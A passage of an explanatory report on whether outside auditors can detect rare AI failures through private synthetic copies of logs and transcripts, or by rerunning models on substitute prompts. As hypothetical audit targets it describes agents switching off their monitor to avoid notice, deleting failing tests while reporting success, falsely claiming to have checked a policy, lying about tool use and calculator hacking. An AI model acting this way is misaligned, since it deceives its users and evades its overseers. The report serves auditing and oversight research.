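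Extra columns can also make a synthetic copy less faithful, even when the dataset is large. A study of loneliness during the COVID-19 pandemic had 113,527 participants and 47 columns, mostly answers to questionnaires. When Kapar and colleagues copied all 47 columns, the confidence intervals for the study's main regression overlapped by only 29% between the original and synthetic data. The overlap rose to 60% when they added up the questionnaire answers before copying and kept only the nine variables that the regression used. An agent log can easily have as many columns, and an auditor may not know in advance which ones to keep.

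### Simulated fairness audits

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) report the experiment most like an outside audit. They trained two prediction models, then acted as an auditor checking whether each model treats racial groups differently. The first model predicts whether a person released on parole in the US state of Georgia will reoffend within three years. The second predicts whether a low-income resident of New York State has public health insurance, so that an agency could direct help to people without it.

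Zaccour and colleagues kept 30% of each dataset for the audits, about 7,750 people in the parole data and 66,500 in the health data. For the parole model, the auditor measured the difference between Black and White people in how often the model predicted reoffending. For the health model, the auditor averaged the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates.

The auditor was tested with three levels of access. At the lowest level, the auditor received only a confusion matrix for each group, a table that counts correct and incorrect positive predictions and correct and incorrect negative ones. At the next level, the auditor had individual records with the model's predictions. In the remaining setup, the auditor had individual records without predictions and had to train an imitation of the model from a description of its type and settings.

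Zaccour and colleagues replaced the individual records with synthetic copies, using three generators from the Synthetic Data Vault along with PrivBayes, the differentially private method that links columns in a network. They fitted the generators to 7,500 parole records and 20,000 health records, and made 100 copies of each dataset with each generator.

Both models had fairly small racial gaps. To see whether the auditor would detect a large one, Zaccour and colleagues constructed a second version of each dataset. They assigned 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the other group. The table gives the share of the auditor's estimates that fell inside the 95% confidence interval from the original data, when the auditor had the model's predictions:

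| What the auditor received | Parole, small gap | Parole, constructed gap | Health, small gap | Health, constructed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula copy | 14% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| CopulaGAN copy | 6% | Under 1% | 7% | Under 1% |
| CTGAN copy | 3% | Under 1% | 6% | Under 1% |
| PrivBayes copy, epsilon 1 | 7% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Random 3% of the real records | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
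| Private confusion matrices, epsilon 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the PrivBayes copies, the groups appeared to be treated alike whether the real gap was small or large, and raising epsilon to 5 made almost no difference. Copies from the other three generators showed a larger gap in the constructed data than in the unaltered data, but it was still smaller than the real gap. An auditor relying on any of these copies could have cleared a biased model. The results were no better when the auditor had to train an imitation of the model.

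A random 3% sample of the real parole records, about 230 people, gave better estimates than a synthetic copy of 7,500. Estimates from a small real sample are noisy, but they are as likely to be too high as too low. Estimates from the synthetic copies were consistently biased towards showing no gap, so the auditor could not have corrected the error by averaging across many copies.

In the unaltered parole data, the copies did better on one other measure, the difference in true positive rates. On that measure, 84% of the PrivBayes estimates and 73% of the Gaussian copula estimates fell inside the interval. PrivBayes probably did well because its copies always showed a gap close to zero, and the real gap happened to be close to zero too.

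These results need some caution because the large gaps were artificial. Real discrimination might leave a different pattern across the columns, which could be easier or harder for a generator to copy. An estimate can also fall just outside a narrow confidence interval and still lead the auditor to the right conclusion.

A racial gap also differs from a rare failure because it is a difference between two averages, and thousands of records contributed to it in the constructed datasets. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a copy would contain the right number of labelled failures. It is more relevant to whether a copy would show when failures happen, because that, like a racial gap, depends on the link between columns. If these generators lost a link that involved thousands of people, an auditor has little reason to trust them to preserve one that involves 59 runs.

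The private confusion matrices worked because they contained only the few numbers the auditor needed. At an epsilon of 0.5, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8, which is small compared with counts in the hundreds or thousands. With an epsilon of 0.05, between 63% and 99% of the estimates still fell inside the interval. Fewer estimates did so when the samples were smaller. With 1,000 records, an epsilon of 0.5 and the constructed gaps, the share was 41% for parole and 8% for health, although Zaccour and colleagues judged that even these estimates were unlikely to lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion.

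In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only confusion matrices to examine the Dutch tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Its findings later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. Zaccour and colleagues still argue that confusion matrices should supplement access to individual records, not replace it.

### A copy made for one question

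Other researchers have reported better results for fairness audits. Zaccour and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Pereira and others saw potential in synthetic data for these audits but found some generators much more reliable than others. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) proposes a complete procedure for auditing a company with a synthetic copy.

The auditor tells the company which groups to compare and how many records to supply. The company runs its model on some of its own data, fits a differentially private generator to the inputs, true outcomes and predictions, and sends the auditor synthetic records. The auditor then calculates the gap between the groups without querying the model.

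The procedure addresses a weakness of the usual alternative, in which an auditor sends test cases to the model. If the test cases don't resemble the company's customers, the auditor may get the wrong answer. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that predicts whether people in California earn more than $50,000. The real gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions was 0.01. When an auditor used people from another state as test cases, the estimate was off by 0.13 on average. A common rule of thumb tolerates a gap of up to 0.2, and data from any of six states would have led the auditor to conclude wrongly that the model exceeded that limit.

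Garcia Bourrée and colleagues made synthetic records with MST and AIM, the private methods that measure small tables and build a joint distribution from them. They set both methods to measure every table that relates group, true outcome and prediction, plus 12 other randomly chosen pairs of columns. On two census datasets, estimates from the synthetic records were much closer to the truth than those an auditor got by querying the model with random test cases.

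Such an auditor is easy to outperform, because the test cases were drawn with every possible value of a column equally likely, regardless of how common it is in the population. The main tests also used an epsilon of 10, which provides little formal privacy protection. Accuracy fell at smaller epsilons, and on the larger dataset the estimates from MST and AIM were unstable at intermediate epsilons.

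The contrast with PrivBayes is still informative, because Zaccour and colleagues' copies did not show the gap, whereas Garcia Bourrée and colleagues ensured that their generators measured it. But the copy adds little if the auditor only wants to know the gap. Group, outcome and prediction are three yes/no columns with eight possible combinations, so the company could publish eight noisy counts instead. The rest of the copy is useful only for other questions, and for those the generator relied on only the 12 random pairs.

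The auditor must also trust the company. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) objects that nothing in the procedure proves the predictions came from the real model. A company could make a biased model look fair by changing the predictions before it sends the records. An AI developer could similarly hide failures by changing the failure column of a synthetic log.

### One unusual patient

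Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, measured what happens to a single record, which none of the tests so far did. They chose five unusual patients from Texas hospital records, such as people with very high bills or an unusually high risk of dying, and tested how much each one influenced what an analyst could learn.

Stadler and colleagues measured how much one unusual patient's record influences an analyst's results. In each trial, a data holder draws 1,000 patient records, which may or may not include the unusual patient, and publishes either the records themselves or a synthetic copy. The analyst uses the published data to train a program that sorts patients into five levels of mortality risk, and the program then classifies a similar patient from the following year. The unusual patient's influence is the difference, over many trials, between how often the program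 is right when the original records include that patient and how often it is right when they don't.

With the real records, one of the five patients changed the chance of a correct prediction by at least 30 percentage points for four of the five test patients. That patient's influence was at most 15 points when the data holder published copies from an ordinary Bayesian network, and at most 6 points with PrivBayes at an epsilon of 1.

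In this case the patient's presence had made the predictions worse, so an analyst who only wanted accurate predictions would have welcomed losing that influence. But the copies also weakened useful influence. Another patient improved the prediction for a similar person by 19 points in the real data and by only 2 points with PrivBayes. For an auditor, the loss matters more than whether the influence helped or hurt the predictions. If one strange run in a log of 1,000 reveals how a model can fail, the copy may retain little trace of it.

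Stadler and colleagues compared the copies with a simpler method that the English health service has used to anonymise records. This method groups categories, removes rows with rare values and caps each number at its 95th percentile. The remaining records kept most of their influence. But the method would not help with rare labelled failures, because it would delete the run in which the model switched off its monitor and cap the number of commands in any runaway run.

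The same study measured privacy with a linkage game, a membership inference attack on one chosen patient. To prepare, the attacker fits the same kind of generator to other hospital records, with and without that patient's record, and trains a classifier to tell the resulting copies apart. The privacy gain score is 1 if the copy gives the attacker no advantage over guessing and 0 if the attacker is always right.

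Ordinary generators protected randomly chosen patients almost perfectly, but outliers were much less safe. Four of the five unusual patients had an average gain below 0.8 with all three ordinary generators, and for one of them CTGAN's copies gave a gain below 0.005, so the attacker almost always guessed correctly. A copy can expose an unusual person and still be of little use for studying unusual people, because an attacker can detect a record from a trace as small as a shifted average, while an auditor needs enough detail to understand what happened.

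### A leak in the private generators

Stadler and colleagues tested these attacks on existing software for PrivBayes and PATEGAN, a private neural generator, and found less protection than differential privacy should provide. At an epsilon of 0.1, the guarantee implies a privacy gain of at least 0.89, but two of the five hospital outliers had a gain below 0.1.

They found the cause in the code. Both programs need to know the possible categories in each column and the range of each numerical column. For convenience, the software read this information from the original data without adding noise. A rare category or an extended range in the copy could therefore reveal that a particular patient was in the original data.

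Stadler and colleagues fixed both programs so that users had to supply the categories and ranges separately. For the hospital data, they took the categories from a public description and the ranges from another year's records. Most of the outliers then received the promised protection.

The repair made the copies much less accurate. The average charge for a hospital room was between $9,000 and $11,000 in the real data, but between $218,000 and $232,000 in copies from the ordinary Bayesian network, which used the same outside ranges. The software divided each numerical column into 25 bins, so a few very large bills in the other year's records probably made the lowest bin hundreds of thousands of dollars wide. Using the exact ranges reduced the average error from about $215,000 to $9,000, but the outliers lost most of their protection again.

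A developer who copies an agent log faces the same choice. Suppose most runs contain about 40 commands and the developer, to be safe, declares a range from 0 to 50,000. With 25 equal bins, the lowest bin covers 0 to 2,000. A generator that picks values evenly within a bin would give ordinary runs an average of about 1,000 commands, and an auditor could no longer distinguish a normal run from one stuck in a loop. Narrower bins at the low end would help, provided the developer can choose them without looking at the private data.

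Even common statistics were less accurate in the repaired versions. A program trained on 1,000 real records to predict mortality risk was right 72% of the time. Its accuracy was 68% when trained on copies from the ordinary Bayesian network and 62% on copies from PrivBayes, even though the epsilon of 10 was a very loose privacy limit.

### Why the results differ

El Emam's group and Zaccour's both checked whether estimates from a synthetic copy fell inside the original data's confidence interval. More than 83% did in El Emam's study, and almost none did in Zaccour's. Zaccour's test was stricter, which explains part of the difference. Other things being equal, a confidence interval from 66,500 records is almost seven times narrower than one from 1,420, so a small bias that goes unnoticed in a medical study can push an estimate outside the interval in a large audit. The stricter test cannot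 explain why PrivBayes copies showed no gap when the gap in the original data was large.

The generators also differed. Zaccour and colleagues' audits did not use sequential synthesis or adversarial random forests, which produced the best medical results. Both the medical experiments and the audits used CTGAN, and its medical results were mixed too.

The number of cases behind a result matters too, and so does whether someone designed the copy around the pattern in question:

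| Pattern | Cases behind it | Did someone design the copy around it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Emam and colleagues: effects on common outcomes | About 170 to 570 | No | Close to the original with sequential synthesis |
| Kapar and colleagues: diabetes, identified before copying | 371 | Yes | Close to the original |
| Kapar and colleagues: diabetes, identified after copying | 371 | No | Partly preserved |
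| Kapar and colleagues: high blood pressure in the comparison group | 6 | No | About doubled |
| Zaccour and colleagues: constructed racial gaps | Thousands | No | Understated |
| Garcia Bourrée and colleagues: fairness gaps | Thousands | Yes | Close to the original at an epsilon of 10 |
| Stadler and colleagues: influence of one patient | 1 | No | Mostly lost |

Analyses of synthetic data can succeed even when the event is rare. Type 1 diabetes affected fewer than four people in 1,000, but the study was large enough to include 371 cases. Even thousands of cases do not guarantee success if the generator fails to capture the link between the relevant columns.

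These experiments give some grounds for optimism about the 59 runs with misused passwords. The developer has already labelled the failure and could choose a generator that closely models how it relates to a few important columns, such as the task and the tools. Kapar and colleagues' copies kept counts of this size fairly well, although their heart attack study had only 1,713 participants and 12 columns, and they used no differential privacy. The 12 false claims about the refund policy are a harder case, because nobody knows to design the copy around them and they are far fewer than the diabetes cases were.

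## Can conversations and agent transcripts be copied as tables can?

An auditor would need the transcripts, or a good copy of them, to find the 12 false claims about the refund policy. Language models can now write such copies, and several methods guarantee differential privacy. These methods work best on short texts about common subjects, but a rare failure may take up only one sentence of a long transcript.

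### Why a transcript is harder to copy than a row

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The forty-page transcript of run 73,306 might have 25,000 of them. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, most research on private copies has produced texts no longer than a few hundred tokens.

The parts of a transcript also depend on each other. If the model deletes a file at step 10, a list of files at step 30 must not include it. In the original run, a real computer ensured this, but a text generator makes up the tools' output. Because the generator writes from beginning to end, it can keep events in order better than the Synthetic Data Vault's linked tables can, but it still has to stay consistent for forty pages.

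In the refund runs, the agent fails by writing one sentence, such as "I have checked our refund policy", without having done what it claims. A copy that instead says "our policy allows refunds within 30 days" keeps the subject, tone and outcome of the conversation but loses the failure. Automatic comparisons can easily miss the change because many of them use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two long transcripts that differ in one sentence usually have almost the same embedding.

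The privacy unit is also harder to choose for transcripts than for tables. If the developer treats each paragraph of a transcript as a record, the copy will look better at the same epsilon, but the guarantee will protect only individual paragraphs. Protecting whole users is stronger but still has gaps. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of many people pasting the same secret document into a chatbot, where removing any one person's data does not remove the secret.

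### Fine-tuning and private prediction

Four kinds of method are in use, and they need very different amounts of data. The figures for the first three come from Ponomareva and colleagues:

| Method | Real texts needed | Size of the copy | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fine-tuning | Preferably over 10,000 | Unlimited | Yes |
| Private prediction | About 1,000 for every 25 short texts | Small | Yes |
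| Private evolution | Can work with under 1,000 | No larger than the original | Yes |
| Rewriting | One | Usually one text for each original | Usually no |

Private fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on public text and trains it further on the original transcripts. The developer puts a short heading before each transcript, such as "customer refund, no failure". As with other private neural generators, the training limits each transcript's influence and adds noise. Afterwards, the developer supplies a heading and the model writes a new transcript to match it.

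This method gives the best quality when data are plentiful, and it also works best on material unlike the model's earlier training. The example log has enough transcripts in total, but only 59 would have a heading for password misuse. The model would still write transcripts under that heading, but it would rely largely on what it had learned about passwords from public text.

Private prediction leaves the model unchanged and adds the protection while the model generates text. The program puts, say, 100 real transcripts into 100 separate prompts, each asking for a similar text. For each prompt, the model scores every possible next token. The program averages the scores, draws one token at random, favoring those with higher scores, adds it to all the prompts and repeats. Each token uses up some of the privacy budget.

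Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, reduce the privacy cost by limiting only the part of each score that comes from private text. For each token, the average is

*s* = *s*₀ + (1/*B*) × the sum over all *B* transcripts of clip(*s*ᵢ − *s*₀)

Here *s*₀ is the token's score without any private text, *s*ᵢ is its score with transcript *i* in the prompt, and "clip" caps the size of each difference at a limit *C*. In tests on medical notes, a limit of about 1 left more than 95% of the differences unchanged. The method needed at most one-eighth of the computation of earlier methods for the same quality and privacy, and it wrote texts of several hundred tokens.

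Under this formula, one transcript can move a token's score by at most *C*/*B*. With *C* at 1 and *B* at 100, that changes the token's weight in the draw by about 1%. If only one of the 100 transcripts in a batch contains a false claim, the claim becomes hardly more likely to appear in the copy. A rare failure like this could carry over only if several failing transcripts happened to be in the same batch.

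The yield is also low. The table's figure of 25 texts assumes that each text is 200 tokens long and that epsilon is 10. At that rate, the 100,000 runs would produce 2,500 texts, each less than a hundredth as long as the transcript of run 73,306.

### Private evolution

Private evolution generates synthetic text without training a model on the original data. A public language model first writes a pool of candidate texts from a general prompt. For each real transcript, the program finds the candidate with the closest embedding and gives it one vote. It adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the most popular candidates, and asks the public model to write variations on them. These candidates and their variations form the next pool. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) adapted an earlier version of this procedure, which was for images, to text.

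The developer can use the best model available, because the method needs only the model's output. But the model's training must already cover the subject, and someone must write a suitable first prompt without looking at the private data.

McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, give the standard deviation of the noise in each vote count as

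σ = 2√(*T* × ln(1.25/δ))/ε

where *T* is the number of rounds. For ten rounds, an epsilon of 1 and the δ used earlier for the example log, σ is about 23 votes. (This hides the replacement of one record by another. Hiding only an addition or a removal takes about 16.)

Suppose that in three of the program repairs, the model deleted the tests that the program was failing and reported that every test had passed. Because nobody has labelled this failure, nobody knows to ask for examples of it, and the public model probably writes no candidate about deleted tests in the first round. The three votes then go to ordinary program repairs, and the failure is lost in that round.

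Suppose one candidate does describe deleted tests and is the closest match for all three transcripts. It gets three votes plus noise of about 23. If 2,000 of the pool's 8,000 candidates survive, and surviving takes about 30 noisy votes, this candidate has a 12% chance of surviving, compared with 9% for a candidate with no votes.

If the candidate survives, it enters the next round with three variations, and the four texts share the same three votes. On average, about 0.4 of the four will survive that round. The chance that any descendant remains after ten rounds is below one in 10,000. The public model might reintroduce deleted tests by accident while varying another candidate, but that text would not be based on the three real transcripts.

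Small groups can disappear even without noise. McMillan and colleagues describe a dataset in which one group has 70% of the records and another has 30%. The program keeps three candidates at a time, starting with two from the large group and one from the small group. It writes two variations on each. The large group's votes are now split four ways, at 17.5% each, and the small group's two ways, at 15% each. The program keeps the three candidates with the most votes, which all belong to the large group. The small group may never return, because the variations stay close to the texts they came from.

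In a simulation with 2,000 points, the usual rule of keeping the most popular candidates immediately dropped a cluster that held 10% of the data, and the cluster did not return in 20 rounds. The test was harsh because the program kept only three candidates at a time. McMillan and colleagues' repaired version chooses candidates that are both popular and spread across the data. They prove that it finds every sufficiently large and well-separated cluster if some candidate starts near each one. The required size grows with the square root of the number of records, which is 316 for 100,000 records, and other factors in the formula raise the requirement further. The proof therefore does not cover a cluster of three records, or even 59.

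A larger pool makes it more likely that some candidate describes the failure, but it also spreads the votes more thinly. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SelPE* that the signal-to-noise ratio falls with the number of candidates to the power of 1.5, so quadrupling the pool cuts the ratio to an eighth. Their method, designed for small collections of records that mix text with fixed fields, uses the privacy budget to choose one best candidate at a time. A developer might apply it to the 59 password runs alone, where the failure is the common pattern, but could not do the same for the three runs with deleted tests until someone had found them.

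Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, point out that users' texts contain evidence of how deployed systems fail, yet they deliberately leave out rare ones. Their method groups texts with similar embeddings, publishes noisy averages of the large groups only, and turns those averages back into text. They add a second guarantee, that the copy will very probably contain nothing close to a text with few neighbours. This makes sense for protecting a user with an unusual illness, but it would also remove an unusual failure. The 12 refund runs would be lost for a different reason, since they have thousands of ordinary refund conversations as neighbours and would be averaged together with them.

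### Rewriting real transcripts

A developer can instead have a language model rewrite each transcript with different names, places and details. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) describes a version in which a second model tries to guess private facts about the writer, and the first keeps revising until the guesses fail. Rewriting is the only one of the four methods that could plausibly preserve the single run with the monitor switched off, because that run gets its own rewritten version.

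One-to-one rewriting is weak on privacy. *SYNBENCH* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out of its comparison because the method either breaks the differential privacy guarantee or requires a much stricter form of it that protects every record separately.

Ma and Rajtmajer try to combine the approaches. Their program masks personal details, writes several more abstract versions of each real text, and adds noise when it chooses among them. A language model then writes variations on the chosen version, and the program discards the results closest to the originals. The noise hides which version was the best match, but all the versions came from the private text, so differential privacy covers only the choice. The final filter is also a problem for an auditor because it may discard the most faithful copy of a failure.

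Starting from real texts improves quality. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts and neither method added privacy noise, a small model trained on rewritten Reddit posts about financial hardship predicted tokens in real posts with 32.8% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for one trained on posts from private evolution. On medical abstracts, which are more standardised, the two methods were almost equal, at 36.1% and 35.8%.

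### Measured quality

The benchmark closest to an AI developer's data is *Struct-Bench*. Wang, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Struct-Bench*, copied 3,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, among other datasets. They checked whether each synthetic conversation had the right format, with labelled turns that alternate between the person and the model. They also measured recall, roughly the share of real conversations that have a synthetic one close by. At an epsilon of 4, the results were:

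| Method | Right format | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Private fine-tuning, GPT-2 | 0% | 0% |
| Private fine-tuning with instructions, GPT-2 | 55% | 31% |
| Private evolution, GPT-2 | 57% | 33% |
| Private evolution, GPT-4o | 86% | 15% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt and no private data | 87% | 26% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without privacy, GPT-2 | 53% | 66% |

Private evolution with GPT-4o covered less of the variety in the real data than GPT-4o did without seeing any private data. Voting seems to have concentrated the copy on popular kinds of conversation, which is the opposite of what an auditor needs. No method got the format right more than 19% of the time on peer reviews of scientific papers, where replies form a tree. Private evolution with GPT-4o produced almost entirely realistic texts for these reviews, but its recall was 2%.

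The models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-2 and GPT-4o and would probably handle the format much better, but a model that writes better does not make a small group's votes easier to distinguish from the noise.

Two of the remedies Wang and colleagues tried would be dangerous in a safety audit. One asks a language model to repair badly formatted conversations. In their illustration, the repair moves part of the model's answer into the user's question, so the copy misstates who said what. The other keeps only the user's questions from each surviving candidate and has a language model write new answers. This increased variety, but it replaces the original model's answers, which the auditor wants to examine.

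Sun and colleagues tested synthetic copies of specialist medical, financial and legal texts, at epsilons from 0.5 to 4, by training classifiers on the copies and scoring the classifiers on real text. For sentences from cancer research with ten possible labels, a classifier trained on the real data had an F1 score of 72 out of 100. The score was 48 with a copy made by fine-tuning without privacy, and 12 with a copy made by private fine-tuning at an epsilon of 4. Always choosing the most common label scores 9. No method was best on every dataset, and copies were worse when the private texts differed more from the generator's earlier training data. Logs from an unreleased agent with its own tools may differ a great deal from that data.

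Strong privacy also makes generated texts shorter. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five models on three collections of texts, including interviews about how someone died that average 180 tokens. At an epsilon of 1, three of the models wrote interviews averaging 31, 68 and 105 tokens, compared with 184 to 203 without privacy. If agent transcripts shrank as much, they would be missing many of the steps in which something could go wrong.

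The same study comes closest to testing rare topics. A classifier trained on the copied interviews at an epsilon of 1 identified the cause of death with 84% to 87% accuracy, compared with 89% when trained on real interviews. A second task sorted book summaries into 227 genres, with an average of about 73 summaries per genre. Accuracy was 31% to 40% with copies made without privacy protection, but only 9% to 10% at an epsilon of 1. The private copies therefore preserved broad categories much better than fine ones. Even 73 examples is far more than the 12 refund runs, and a genre affects a whole summary, whereas a false claim takes up one sentence. None of these three benchmarks includes agent transcripts with tool calls.

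### What a synthetic transcript can prove

Unlike an original transcript, a synthetic one is written by the generator and does not record what the audited model did. If the copy contains a run in which an agent switches off its monitor, an auditor learns what such a failure might look like. The run does not prove that the audited model ever behaved that way, because generators learn from public text that includes research and fiction about misbehaving AI. In the deleted-tests example, a candidate with three real votes was only slightly more likely to survive a round than one with none, so finding deleted tests in the copy would be very weak evidence that the audited model had deleted any.

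Ordinary copying errors can also look like failures, as they can in tables. If the generator copies an honest refund conversation but omits the step where the model opens the policy file, the copy contains a false claim that the audited model never made.

Unintended copying errors can also hide failures. Developers train most public language models to refuse harmful requests. Such a model might decline to copy one of the 900 successful attacks, or replace the dangerous answer with a refusal. It might also soften the wording, changing "I switched off the monitor to avoid being noticed" to "I paused the monitor during the repair". In private evolution, if every candidate is harmless, the harmful transcripts' votes go to harmless texts. The copy then makes the audited model look safer than it is.

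Generators that refuse to write harmful replies, or soften them, should be less of a problem with private fine-tuning, because the developer can start from a model without refusal training, and it learns to write harmful replies from the original transcripts. None of the benchmarks above measured how often generators refuse or soften. The developer may also remove dangerous details on purpose.

Rewritten transcripts are better evidence in one respect, because each corresponds to a real run. An auditor who finds a suspicious passage can ask the developer to check that run, but must still rely on the developer's answer.

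### Developing graders and analysis code

These objections matter less if the auditor uses the copy only to prepare tools. One such tool is a grader, a program that checks transcripts for a particular failure and is often a language model with instructions. To build a grader for false claims, an auditor needs realistic transcripts, some with a false claim and some without, but the events in them don't have to be real. The auditor can also use the copy to check that the analysis code reads tool calls correctly and handles missing entries. The developer could then run the finished grader and code on the original transcripts.

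The cause-of-death results suggest this can work for common categories, but the cancer research results show it can fail badly. A grader that finds 95% of the false claims in a copy may do worse on the original data, particularly if the generator made the failures milder or more obvious than real ones. The grader's accuracy has to be measured on real transcripts that people have labelled.

To train a classifier, an auditor may not need a copy of private data. In *Struct-Bench*, a classifier trained on conversations that GPT-4o generated through private evolution labelled real conversations with 39% accuracy. The accuracy was 38% when GPT-4o wrote the training conversations from a prompt alone. A developer could therefore publish the exact format of its transcripts and let auditors invent their own examples, without using any of the privacy budget.

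## Can outsiders find rare failures by running the model on substitute prompts?

An auditor can also keep the real AI model and replace only the private inputs. For example, the auditor could write 10,000 refund requests, supply an invented policy file, and check whether the model opened the file before saying that it had. The customers and the policy would be fictitious, but any false claim would come from the audited model, whereas a false claim in a synthetic transcript comes from the generator.

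Running substitute prompts replicates the developer's test rather than reanalyzing its data, so it cannot show whether the developer counted its 59 password runs correctly. It also requires access to the model, which outsiders may not have before release. The accuracy of the resulting failure rate depends on how closely the substitute prompts resemble real use, and on whether the model behaves differently when it notices that they are substitutes.

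### Regenerating the next reply

The most realistic inputs are the openings of past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them to forecast a new model's behaviour, a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes random conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the resulting rates with the forecast.

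Suppose a customer asks in their third message whether a refund is allowed. The new model receives the conversation up to that point, including the old model's first two replies, and writes its own third reply. The simulation stops there because the customer wrote their real fourth message in reply to the old model. In early trials, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

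The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The measured rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use. They may underrepresent requests for help with crimes, since people may well prefer temporary chats for those.

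### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates from three releases and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold difference counts the same at any level. Some kinds of misbehaviour were hundreds of times more common than others, so the high correlation mainly shows that the method can tell common failures from rare ones.

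A harder baseline for the forecasts to beat is the assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were better than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average, so the researchers' main preregistered hypothesis failed. The forecasts were more useful when behaviour changed, beating the baseline in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

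These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is encouraging for an auditor interested in the 12 refund runs, because falsely claiming to have checked a file is similar to the lie in those runs. The rate of these false claims tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly.

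The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of about 3. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own release. These conversations had the right openings, so any remaining error had to come from the artificial setting in which the model wrote its replies. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the live product, and they have since fixed it. They estimate that the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect setting.

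Deployment simulation can also uncover unlabelled failures, because it produces complete replies that a person or program can search for anything unusual. Calculator hacking was unlabelled when it first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on simulated replies and concluded that it would have revealed the behaviour before release. This is only one example, and calculator hacking was a fairly common failure.

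For GPT-5.4, a similar audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming they would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, the researchers could rule out new failures with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000. The false refund claims, at 12 per 100,000, would be well above this limit, but switching off a monitor once in 100,000 runs would fall below it.

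### Agents and their tools

An agent's next step depends on files, programs and websites outside the conversation. The developer often cannot recreate these exactly, and letting an untested agent act on live systems to see whether it does damage would be reckless. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to generate the tools' responses. The tool outputs are fictional, as in a synthetic transcript, but the tested agent still makes the decisions.

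They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

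The judge was based on GPT-5.4, the same model that simulated the tool responses, so a stronger judge might spot more differences. The result is also of limited help to an outside auditor, who would lack most of the aids.

### Public conversations

Outsiders can apply the same method to WildChat, a public set of a million conversations. Its creators collected them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new last reply. They graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those in OpenAI's private data.

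Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would usually mean a true rate between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so even forecasts this imprecise could separate common failures from rare ones. Running GPT-5.1 on WildChat prompts also reproduced calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although that behaviour did not exist when people wrote the prompts.

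Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour associated with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the other categories. Only one forecast in 20 missed by more than a factor of 11, so a few very large misses probably account for much of this difference. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. In the sample, about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

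An outside grader usually cannot see the model's written reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for replies that concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll could measure all these errors only because OpenAI holds the private conversations. An auditor with only WildChat can count failures but cannot tell which counts are badly wrong. OpenAI could publish a typical error for each kind of misbehaviour, but the auditor would have to trust those figures, which might not apply to another company's models. Contamination is also a risk, since a developer could train a model to behave well on WildChat without making it equally safe elsewhere.

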